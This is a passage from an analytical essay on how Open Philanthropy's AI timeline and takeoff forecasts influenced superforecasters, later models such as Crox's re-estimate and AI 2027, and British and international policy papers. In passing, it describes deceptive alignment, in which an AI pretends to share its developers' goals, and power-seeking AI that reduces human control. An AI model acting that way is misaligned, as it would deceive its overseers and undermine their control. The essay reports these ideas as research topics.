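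Even completely changing the superforecasters' minds about when AGI would arrive might not have made them very worried. The 78 who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median chance of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Hadshar, the figure rose to 1% when the survey told them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, which is still half of the 2% that AI experts gave without that assumption. Making superforecasters as worried as the experts would also require convincing them that AGI is dangerous. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI tries to do this, but the two forecast reports mostly do not.

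The two groups still largely agreed about where the next resources should go. When the institute asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, or assign 100 new researchers, both gave the largest share to AI, before the tournament and after it. But when the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on such risks, superforecasters in the later survey put nuclear weapons first and AI second. The agreement makes it harder to argue that donors had to accept the foundation's forecasts before funding AI safety, because people who thought AI had less than a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century already wanted to spend more on reducing that risk.

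### A longer debate with fewer people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive, eight-week project called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants spent a median of 80 hours on the project in one group and 31 in the other.

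The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or exposure to opposing views couldn't explain the disagreement, because participants had so much of both that their beliefs would otherwise have changed more. That seems right about these 22 people, but the institute had chosen them because they disagreed so strongly. Few of them can have been undecided, and undecided readers are probably the easiest for a foundation's report to persuade. Open Philanthropy also funded the study, and its staff referred some of the participants who were concerned about AI risk. Those participants had probably known the foundation's arguments for years.

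The institute subtitled its first report on the project "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration". The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), mentions only the method's limits.

The superforecasters would have done better on some questions if they had listened more to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 of the tournament's short-range forecasts, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than they had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all subjects, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A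 superforecaster in 2022 had no obvious reason to think the experts were better forecasters in general, and an accurate forecast about a mathematics test in 2025 is not strong evidence that its forecaster is right about extinction by 2100.

### What machine-learning researchers thought of the texts

Everyone in the tournament had volunteered to spend months debating existential risks. In a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns looked for more typical readers by randomly selecting people who had published at the main machine-learning conferences in 2021. They showed these researchers several introductory texts on AI safety and asked them to rate how much they liked and agreed with each one. Each text had 28 to 30 readers. The researchers preferred texts written for a machine-learning audience over philosophical ones. The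 texts they preferred tended to be technical and written by other machine-learning researchers.

Two texts by Open Philanthropy staff, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and an essay by Cotra, were unpopular in the study. One commenter observed that these were perhaps the two texts that dealt most directly with existential risk, so readers may have disliked the message more than its presentation. The commenter also doubted that many people had spent the hour or more it takes to read Carlsmith's report.

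The study reveals little about the two forecast reports. Cotra's essay was about the danger from AI, not her timelines, and Davidson had not yet published his takeoff model. Ratings are also a poor measure of persuasion. A researcher who already agreed with a text might rate it highly without learning anything, while another might dislike Carlsmith's report and still come away thinking AI was riskier than they had supposed. The ratings do suggest that a philosophical style that works on LessWrong can put off the people who build AI.

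Conversation may work better than reading. Five or six months after Gates interviewed AI researchers, 51% of them reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. "A lasting effect" is vague, and without a comparison group it's hard to know how many would have changed their minds anyway. Still, the figure fits the career surveys, in which meeting people mattered more than reading reports.

### The foundation's own contest

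In March 2023, Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest to invite challenges to its own views. Although the foundation had already published both of the well-known forecast reports, the judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. All of these estimates were below the probability that Cotra's revised median implies, although her definition may not match theirs exactly.

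The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners, who shared the $225,000: two received $50,000 each, two $37,500 and two $25,000. At least four of them argued for later AI or lower risk. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in advanced AI, whether safe or unsafe, within 30 years. David Wheaton put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, at under 1%. If these essays had persuaded the panel, its estimates should have fallen.

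Schukraft gives no revised estimates and doesn't say whether any winning entry changed a judge's mind. He explains that the judges did not endorse every argument and sometimes liked an essay because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected. Winning a prize is therefore no evidence that an essay persuaded anybody. The Future Fund's fixed thresholds would have been a much better test of persuasion.

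Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament report, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". In December 2022 the foundation had also recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research. It was clearly willing to pay people who disagreed with it, but the announcement doesn't mention any change in its views or grants, so it is unclear whether the foundation moved any closer to the superforecasters' views.

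### The experiment nobody has run

No one appears to have published a controlled test of whether reading the biological anchors report or the takeoff model changes people's beliefs. No one seems to have tested the AI forecasts and scenarios of 2025 and 2026 this way either.

A basic version would be fairly simple. Researchers would recruit people who hadn't read Cotra's report and ask them for their probability of transformative AI by 2050. They would then randomly assign half of them to read Karnofsky's half-hour summary, and the rest to read an equally long text about AI that contains no forecast. Six months later, they would ask everyone the same question again and calculate:

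effect = (average change among readers of the summary) − (average change among the others)

For example, the first group's average might rise from 20% to 32%, while the second group's rises from 20% to 27% because an impressive new model has come out in the meantime. The summary's effect would then be 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points. Researchers who surveyed only the summary's readers would attribute all 12 points to it.

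The experiment would need far more people than the existing studies had. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 25 points, a test with the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect needs about 16 × 25² ÷ 5² = 400 people in each group. Researchers could probably find 800 engineers or students, but not 800 billionaires or heads of AI policy, whose beliefs may affect funding and regulation more.

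The same design could separate deference from persuasion by argument. Researchers could give each reader the same account of Cotra's model with either her original median of 2050 or her revised one of 2040, then tell everyone about both at the end. If readers who saw 2050 had a median forecast of 2052, and readers who saw 2040 had one of 2047, their forecasts would differ by half the gap between Cotra's two medians, even though both groups read the same arguments.

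The wording of the questions would have to stay fixed, because small changes can greatly affect the answers. In the survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages, a larger difference than any forecast report is likely to make.

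Researchers should also record what participants do, for example by letting each person divide a small sum among charities, or by offering everyone a place on an AI safety course and counting who attends. AGI Safety Fundamentals could have run an inexpensive test in early 2022 by moving Karnofsky's summary to the last week for half of its discussion groups and surveying all participants just before that week. With about 150 participants, a single round could have detected only a large effect, of about 12 points, but the organisers could have combined several rounds.

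Researchers can no longer measure how the report affected its first readers. In 2020, many of them had seen little more advanced than GPT-3, and a median forecast of 2050 could still shock them, but someone reading the report for the first time in 2026 may find that date reassuringly distant.

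## Successor models and the record of the forecasts

Readers rarely record how a forecast changed their minds, but anyone who builds a new forecasting model has to show its parts, which can be compared with Cotra's. Her model has three main parts: a rule that transformative AI becomes affordable once the largest training run meets the compute requirement, estimates of that requirement based on brains and evolution, and growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms. Davidson added a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A forecaster who keeps the rule has inherited part of Cotra's model, even if their date is decades away from hers, but not if they only mention her date and argue from other premises.

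### Kokotajlo's version of Cotra's model

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called Cotra's report the best thing ever written on AI timelines. A commenter quotes more of his praise in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He compared her framework to a climate model, and rival methods to extending a chart of past temperatures or polling people with vaguely related credentials. He thought it was a mistake to average her result with those of other methods, and that everyone's timelines should come from some variation on her framework. Even someone who saw data as the real obstacle could use it by raising the 2020 requirement and entering how fast they expected data collection to improve.

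In his own variation, he set the training requirement substantially lower than Cotra did, and he worried that the requirement would also fall faster than she projected. He also wanted to forecast an earlier event, the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how AI turns out.

Only a very large cut in the compute requirement moves the forecast date far. If the effective compute of the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate in the original models, each tenfold cut brings the date forward by 1 ÷ log₁₀(2.5), or about 2.5 years. Getting from 2050 to Kokotajlo's 2030 takes eight such cuts, for example from 10³⁵ FLOP to 10²⁷, which is below even Cotra's lifetime anchor. Kokotajlo could have reached 2030 with fewer cuts because he also expected faster algorithms, but a change on this scale leaves little of the biological basis for the requirement.

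This is why people disagree about whether Kokotajlo's work descends from Cotra's. In the December 2025 thread, one participant remembered a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said he stood on Cotra's shoulders. Kokotajlo himself apparently replied, "Indeed I do think of it that way". Someone else answered that his models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and that he was assigning credit strangely. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors*, a later LessWrong post, similarly argues that Kokotajlo's main improvement was to discard the biological anchors and use his own estimate of the requirement, and that estimating the requirement is the hard part. Another critic, apparently Yudkowsky, asked why people don't just admit that the intuition comes first, if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050.

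Kokotajlo is right about the structure, which follows Cotra's rule, but his critics are right about the date, because the number that determines it is his own. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason not to present either year as implied by biology. Still, sharing a model let Kokotajlo and Cotra see which input they disagreed about, and working with her spreadsheet changed his median. He is one of the clearest examples of a researcher outside the foundation using her report as an input, though he also contributed to the foundation's work. He commented on Davidson's draft and wrote most of the section explaining the framework in the post announcing it.

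### Epoch's website and measurements

The reports' influence on Epoch is easier to establish. Its staff turned Davidson's model into a website that lets visitors change an input, such as the share of the world's chips used to train AI, and see how the forecast dates change. When the model came out, one commenter predicted that future researchers would criticise it and build on it instead of starting from scratch. A later review, printed above Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, calls it "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

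Epoch also began measuring trends that Cotra and Davidson mostly had to guess. By early 2025 it had found that the physical computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year, and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Both rates are inputs to Cotra's model, but Epoch might well have tracked them anyway, since OpenAI had published a chart of rising training computation in 2018, two years before her draft.

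Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* shows that Cotra's extrapolation of trends had more influence than her comparison with the brain. The report extrapolates computation, investment, data, hardware and energy use to 2030, much as Cotra extrapolated spending and prices. But it uses benchmarks of real systems instead of the brain to assess what AI can do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, so a leading AI company was willing to pay for this kind of forecast. Open Philanthropy's grants had already helped Epoch build its forecasting skills.

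### Twelve orders of magnitude

With measured growth rates, anyone can check the forecasts. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, Scott Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is the distance from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to about 10³⁵. If effective compute multiplies by g every year, the wait is

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(g)

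| Yearly growth (g) | Where the figure comes from | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Davidson's original settings, according to Crox | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6 | Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7 | Epoch's measurements, according to Alexander | 11.7 | 2032 |

The 3.6 is probably a mistake, because Alexander gives the same number for Epoch's measured growth in physical computation alone, before any gains from algorithms. The 2.5 comes from John Crox's 2025 re-estimate of Davidson's model and gives a forecast of 2050, the same year as Cotra's. Whichever figure is right, the measured rate shortens the wait by 10 to 18 years.

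The largest part of the error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three and a half years, a gain of between 22% and 41% a year. Epoch puts the gain at 200% a year, or a halving every seven and a half months. Cotra had little evidence to work from. She took a halving time of 16 months from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who had retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest could match AlexNet, the oldest, with 44 times less computation. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had improved slightly faster, halving its running time about every 13 months for 21 years. An older survey of six fields seemed to imply halving times of anywhere from 13 to 36 months.

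She then slowed these rates, partly because researchers couldn't optimise directly for a transformative model and partly because such a model might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She told readers that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some would want to adjust in the opposite direction.

According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while the most advanced systems still had a lot of room to improve. Even if Cotra had used the image-recognition rate unchanged, her estimate of algorithmic progress would have been only 68% a year.

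Her model also limited the total improvement in algorithms by 2100 to a factor of 100 for the short-horizon anchor, 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor. At Epoch's rate, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over six years, so algorithms would have reached the medium-horizon limit by about 2026. Correcting the rate without lifting these limits would have helped for only a few years.

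Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to the current consensus, but the calculation still leaves a gap of a few years. Davidson's original settings combine growth of about 1.9-fold a year in physical computation with about 1.3-fold in algorithms. Replacing the 1.3 with 3 gives 5.7-fold growth overall and a wait of 16 years, until 2036. The remaining gap comes from physical computation. Alexander says the original forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate but did not account for companies training each model for longer.

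Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 looks good. Epoch has estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February, cost about $400 million.

### Crox's re-estimate

Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's interactive model, which predicts full automation in about 2040 with its original settings. Users of the model set algorithmic progress indirectly, through the growth in research effort and the yield from that effort. By default, each doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings in software quality. Crox kept that yield and raised the growth in effort to 2.4-fold a year, so that software quality would grow about 3-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). He also raised the annual growth in the share of chips used for training from 55% to 150%.

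His second change was to the requirement, which he lowered from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to 2 × 10³².

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox also sketched three scenarios with a slower or faster AI economy, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035. Their mean is 2030, the date that Alexander and others repeat. Alexander describes it as the result of running Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers, but this is only partly right, because the model gives a date of late 2034 with Epoch's growth rates.

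The other half rests on Crox's rough estimates that the best AI systems of late 2024 were trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson had estimated that automating 100% of tasks would take six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP than automating 1%. Starting from 2.5%, about 5.3 orders of magnitude remain, which puts full automation at 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. To support the 2.5% figure, Crox cites METR tests in which such systems did about as well as human researchers working for four hours, and Epoch's interviews with researchers. He admits that the percentage is hard to ground in data, and that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would shift the forecast substantially.

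Crox reversed Davidson's method. Davidson took the requirement for AGI from Cotra's framework and worked back to the point where AI becomes useful, while Crox began with what AI could do and worked forward. A smaller gap therefore delays AGI in Davidson's model, because AI starts to help with research later, but brings it closer in Crox's by lowering the requirement. In Crox's model, Cotra's comparison with the brain no longer sets the date. Biology still has a small influence on the estimate of the gap, since Davidson had drawn on how animals' abilities change with brain size. One such comparison, described in Alexander's 2023 review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, suggests a small gap because the brains of more and less able people differ by less than a factor of ten in computation. Davidson settled on a range from one to nine orders of magnitude.

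Crox's post is a revision by someone in the same circle, since he thanks Davidson for extensive discussion. Parts of it are already out of date. He estimated that the data centres for training the best models of 2027 would cost about $10 billion, and later agreed with a commenter that this was probably too low. In his fastest scenario, AI automates everything by the end of 2026, but in August of that year Kokotajlo said that companies had not yet fully automated even AI research.

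The median for roughly the same event has moved from 2053, Davidson's figure for the original framework, to 2043 when he added the feedback loop, and to about 2030 in Crox's version. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. Davidson's figure changed because he altered the structure of the model, while Cotra attributed most of her change to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Only Crox's revision relies heavily on measurements made after the original report, and it also depends on an estimate of 2.5% that nobody could check.

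### Other explanations for the late date

Shah thinks Cotra's date was too late mainly because she ignored the help that AI would give to AI research before it became transformative. Open Philanthropy pointed out the same omission when it published Davidson's report. The omission explains the ten years between 2053 and 2043, but not why effective compute grew so much faster than expected between 2020 and 2025, when, as Alexander notes, AI had barely begun to improve itself.

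Another candidate is test-time compute, which means letting a model work for longer on each question. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors* attributes a huge share of the recent speed-up to it. The paper estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that the extra thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so the gain can't continue for long. Test-time compute isn't part of the growth in training that moved Crox's date to 2034. It may have affected the rest of his revision, because o1, one of the systems on which he based his 2.5%, relies on it.

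According to the same post, if a calculation multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is usually wrong by a factor of four or five. This doesn't hold if one of the guesses is wildly wrong, or for growth rates, whose errors compound. If the estimate of the yearly gain from algorithms is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the error after ten years is a factor of about 4,000.

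Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had pointed out early on that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values, rather than ranges, for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

A less charitable explanation is that social pressure determined the answer in advance. One commenter on Alexander's essay suspected that if Cotra had started with a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. The commenter noted that her 2022 update gave about five reasons for an earlier date, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. To the commenter, this meant a reasonable version of the model could have produced an earlier date in 2020. Alexander replied that Cotra had only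 one usable study of algorithmic progress, which left her little room to adjust the most important input. The commenter conceded that the suspicion is very hard to test. The $1 billion training run is also some evidence against it, because that figure must have sounded extravagant in 2020.

### From models to scenarios

One reader was puzzled that Crox's post had received a tenth as many upvotes as a recent piece of fiction about an AI takeover. Another answered that people respond emotionally to a lively scenario but not to dry numbers. The successors that reached the largest audiences were indeed written as stories or manifestos.

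*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others in April 2025, describes the next few years almost month by month. In the scenario, companies automate AI research in 2027, and AI then improves extremely fast. It went viral and was also read in government. A supplement forecasts how much computation companies will have, and a participant in the December 2025 thread thought its procedure resembled Cotra's in working out who makes the chips, how they make them and who will pay. Davidson had modelled the scenario's central event, the automation of AI research. But the date came largely from extending METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and did not use an estimate of how much a brain computes. Cotra's influence on *AI 2027* is therefore mostly indirect, through the habits of its lead author.

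Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which forecasts AGI by 2027, is closer to Cotra's original arithmetic. He counts orders of magnitude of effective compute, from bigger training runs and better algorithms, and adds a third source of progress that he calls "unhobbling", such as giving a model tools or letting it reason at length. He then predicts that automated researchers will compress years of progress into one, much as in Davidson's model. He compares models to students of different ages instead of to a brain, and puts GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner had worked at the Future Fund, reviewed Davidson's report on economic growth and commented on the takeoff model, so he knew the framework. But he could also have learned the method at OpenAI, where he worked until 2024 and where researchers had studied trends in both compute and algorithms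 before Cotra posted her draft.

### Whether Cotra's horizons became METR's

Alexander credits the biological anchors report with introducing "concepts like 'time horizons'" into general use. METR's version measures how long a task takes a human when a model can complete it 50% of the time, and it has become one of the most common ways to describe AI progress. If the concept came from Cotra, it would be the most widely used idea in her report.

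Cotra's horizon and METR's are different quantities. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes a passage from Cotra's report that approximates training computation as a product, with the horizon in seconds as one factor, so training takes more computation when each example lasts longer. METR's horizon measures what a finished model can do. A model trained mainly to predict the next word has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense but can have one of several hours in METR's.

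Alexander confuses the length of tasks AI can do, which METR measures, with the length of training examples in Cotra's anchors. He says METR's results rule out her shortest horizon because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. But under her short-horizon anchor, training on short examples would be enough if the training run reached 10³⁰ to 10³³ FLOP. Crox estimates that the 2024 systems were at about 10²⁷, even after counting their better algorithms, so their limits are weak evidence about that anchor.

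Alexander cites no document that links METR's measure to Cotra's. A 2023 proposal by Richard Ngo, who designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, matches METR's measure more closely. He proposed rating an AI by how long it can outperform human experts at most tasks. Cotra probably helped make "horizon" a familiar word among people who think about timelines, but the evidence doesn't support crediting her with the measurement.

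### Economists and explosive growth

Similar equations are also weak evidence that Davidson's work influenced the economics of AI. Davidson borrowed his growth models from economists, and Philippe Aghion and colleagues had worked out how automation might accelerate growth before he wrote about it. An economist whose model of AI speeding up research resembles Davidson's may only have drawn on the same literature.

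Davidson's link between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do is more distinctive, and it reappears in Epoch's GATE model (2025). GATE places the link inside a model of the whole economy in which investors decide how much to spend on chips. GATE did inherit this structure from Davidson's model, but Epoch was not an independent adopter, since it had programmed that model and received the foundation's grants.

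### What forecasters still use

Shah said in December 2025 that his own view of timelines was shaped by the line of work that began with biological anchors and by METR's time horizons. He called the first the worst way to predict timelines apart from all the others people had tried. He also thought that the takeoff model had changed people's views more than a stronger defence of Cotra's comparison with nature would have. The takeoff model was also the part of the work that dealt with AI's effect on AI research, which was the main subject of forecasts by 2026.

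*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's second large scenario, recommends that the United States and China agree to slow down AI development. In the scenario they do, and superintelligence (AI better than the best people at everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo explained the scenario in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, an outlet that covers law and national security. The 2030 date is the median forecast of his co-author Thomas Larsen, while Kokotajlo himself expects superintelligence sooner. They chose 2030 partly because *AI 2027* had already covered an earlier date and they wanted their scenarios to reflect their uncertainty. Lawfare also asked Kokotajlo to respond to feedback from people including Davidson, who was by then at Forethought.

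The lasting part of Open Philanthropy's reports is their division of the problem into what the foundation called distance and speed. Forecasters still argue about both, but they now measure them on real AI systems and have mostly dropped the biological estimates that gave Cotra's report its name.

Nobody can score the forecast dates yet, because the event hasn't happened. A commenter in the December 2025 thread proposed a test. He took Yudkowsky's jokes and bets to imply a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone, and guessed that Cotra would have said about 2056 in 2020. He would count Yudkowsky as the winner if such an AI appears before 2037, which he gave a 55% chance, and Cotra if it appears later. He added that Cotra will deserve some credit for pushing against forecasts of AGI by 2027 if they turn out to be far too early.

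## Citations in government and company documents

Government reports and company safety plans often list their sources, so anyone can check whether officials and engineers cited Cotra or Davidson, and for what. A citation doesn't prove influence, since the writer might have made the same claim without the source. But if officials had relied heavily on either report, it would probably appear in their footnotes.

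### Britain's papers for the 2023 summit

The UK government wrote the discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) for the first international AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Seven of the paper's 279 footnotes cite work by Open Philanthropy staff, but none cites the biological anchors report or the takeoff model. An accompanying paper by the Government Office for Science, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, does cite the takeoff model.

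| Work cited | Where | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, a 2023 post on language models | Discussion paper, twice | AI progress has surprised forecasters and experts |
| Davidson, *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023) | Discussion paper, twice | Automating AI research could speed up progress and widen a leading company's advantage |
| Davidson and two Epoch researchers, then forthcoming | Discussion paper | Cheap improvements after training can make a model much more capable |
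| Karnofsky's 2021 overview of forecasts | Discussion paper | Some forecasts give human-level AI more than a 10% chance by 2035 |
| Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI | Discussion paper | An AI pursuing its goals might act to reduce human control |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Annex A | People have made quantitative forecasts about AI |

The discussion paper comes closest to using Cotra's forecast in the Karnofsky footnote. Officials wrote that forecasts based on "historic trends in computing costs and growth in AI research inputs" sometimes give more than a 10% chance by 2035. The biological anchors report was based on computing costs, and Davidson's semi-informative priors were based partly on research inputs, but the footnote mentions neither and links only to Karnofsky's blog. The claim fits Cotra's figure of about 15% better than Davidson's central estimate of 8% for 2036, though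 officials could have used her number without reading her report.

The passage depends little on the one sentence that cites Cotra's work. The sentence before it gives the same figure from surveys of machine-learning researchers, and officials added immediately afterwards that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match people within twenty years.

Davidson's post mattered more to the argument. The discussion paper includes two of his warnings about a fast takeoff, that it leaves less time to respond and that it can put one developer far ahead, and cites him in a footnote for each. It does not include his numbers or his 20%-to-100% definition of takeoff. Officials may have taken their point about automation's effect on the pace of research from Davidson, but they also cited a 2019 report by Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for it, and that report came out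 before either forecast.

The paper's treatment of computing trends looks a lot like Cotra's. The UK government estimated in a footnote that spending on training computation was growing about threefold a year, that the price of computation was falling about 30% a year, and that better algorithms were halving the computation needed each year. Multiplied together as in Cotra's model, these give the yearly growth in effective compute:

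3 × (1 ÷ 0.7) × 2 ≈ 8.6

Davidson's original settings implied growth of about 2.5-fold. At 8.6-fold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Alexander's estimate for AGI take about 13 years to cross, which puts AGI in about 2033. Anyone with the government's figures in October 2023 could have found that Cotra's date was far too late by her own method, but the officials did not do this calculation.

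They probably did not take the method from her either. They called the division into computing power, data and algorithms a "standard analysis" and credited it to OpenAI, Epoch and Ben Buchanan, then of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their spending forecast was also far higher than hers. They started from a reported $50 million for GPT-4 and projected that a single training run could cost $150 billion after seven more years of growth. (Tripling every year gives about $109 billion.) Cotra had expected about $6 billion by 2030.

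About ten footnotes cite Epoch's measurements, and fewer cite Open Philanthropy's staff. The foundation's grants to Epoch therefore influenced this paper more than its own reports did.

The discussion paper's only recommendation is more research on AI risk. This is based on a long list of dangers, including bias, cyberattacks, biological weapons and job losses, most of which would justify research whether AGI was 10 or 50 years away. Officials also said that the paper did not represent government policy.

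### A limited tool

The only direct citation of either forecast report in the two papers is in Annex A, in a paragraph that begins "Quantitative forecasting is a limited tool." Officials gave the takeoff model as one of three examples. In another, an essay entered in Open Philanthropy's contest, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at under 1%. Officials cited these two very different forecasts side by side without endorsing either.

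The officials objected that such forecasts have to make assumptions about the future and can leave out important factors, such as what people might achieve by combining several AI systems, how laws and organisations would respond, and whether the public would accept the technology. They also thought forecasts often came from too narrow a pool of experts and worked better alongside qualitative judgement. Davidson would probably have agreed with some of this, since he had acknowledged that his framework ignored delays between building a system and using it.

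The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 rather than forecasting a date. The scenarios varied in how capable AI was, who controlled it and how well countries cooperated. Its staff had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, after the takeoff model came out. These experts' estimates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. The staff also cited Metaculus and surveys in which the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. The reference list does not include Cotra, whose estimate of 2050 falls within that range.

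They doubted that the date mattered much. They argued that a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, and that a system that falls short of AGI could still be very dangerous. If so, a government can prepare for AI without choosing between Cotra's date and others.

### The International AI Safety Reports

At Bletchley, 30 countries agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to lead it. His team published the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that January and a second edition a year later. Neither edition makes policy recommendations, so even if one cites Open Philanthropy's forecasts, it doesn't use them to support a recommendation.

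The second edition's writers are better evidence of a connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Davidson in its writing group of 24. The group also includes Rose Hadshar, who ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' numbers, and Anson Ho of Epoch, who wrote the illustrated guide to the biological anchors report. So three of the 24 had built one of the two models or worked closely with one. The informal reviewers included Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Marius Hobbhahn, an early critic of Cotra's model.

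Davidson's central question also appears in the summary. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow down, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. In the summary, they don't say how likely each outcome is. For more specific forecasts, they drew on new work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy had funded.

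Davidson had little chance to impose his views. The writing group also included Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of claims that AI will soon transform the world. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest economic gains from AI, was a senior adviser, and representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts. But Davidson's place in the group shows that the people running an intergovernmental report considered him a useful expert. His work for Open Philanthropy probably helped, though by then he had also published a good deal at Forethought.

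### Why Britain turned to frontier AI

British policy on AI changed direction in 2023, and the timing suggests that ChatGPT was the cause. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the history for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that Open Philanthropy has funded. In 2018 a House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". The government preferred to let existing regulators deal with particular uses of AI, and it worried mainly about bias, transparency and jobs.

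Cotra posted her draft in September 2020. Over the next two years the government published a plan for digital regulation, a national AI strategy and a policy paper on AI regulation, and kept its light-touch approach in all three. The strategy did end with a section proposing future work on catastrophic risks, but in the policy paper, published in July 2022, the government still asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. Within a year of ChatGPT's release that November, the government had announced an AI Safety Institute and hosted the summit.

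Ritchie and colleagues attribute the change to ChatGPT, which they write galvanised concern that the existing approach was insufficient. They also mention earlier warnings about advanced AI from Stephen Hawking, Nick Bostrom and Bill Gates, all made by 2015. The idea of a summit wasn't new either, since the same Lords committee had proposed holding an international meeting on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019.

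The biological anchors report was public for more than two years without any visible effect on British policy. The takeoff model's influence is harder to assess because it came out two months after ChatGPT, so any effect it had on officials would look like part of their reaction to ChatGPT. It could have helped officials who were already worried about AI decide which risks to focus on, and the footnotes citing Davidson are consistent with that.

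GovAI's researchers want Britain to set up a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, which they present as a way to balance economic growth against risk. Their argument depends on the possibility that AI will become very powerful, which most people in British policy had accepted by 2025, but not on when it might do so.

### The compute thresholds

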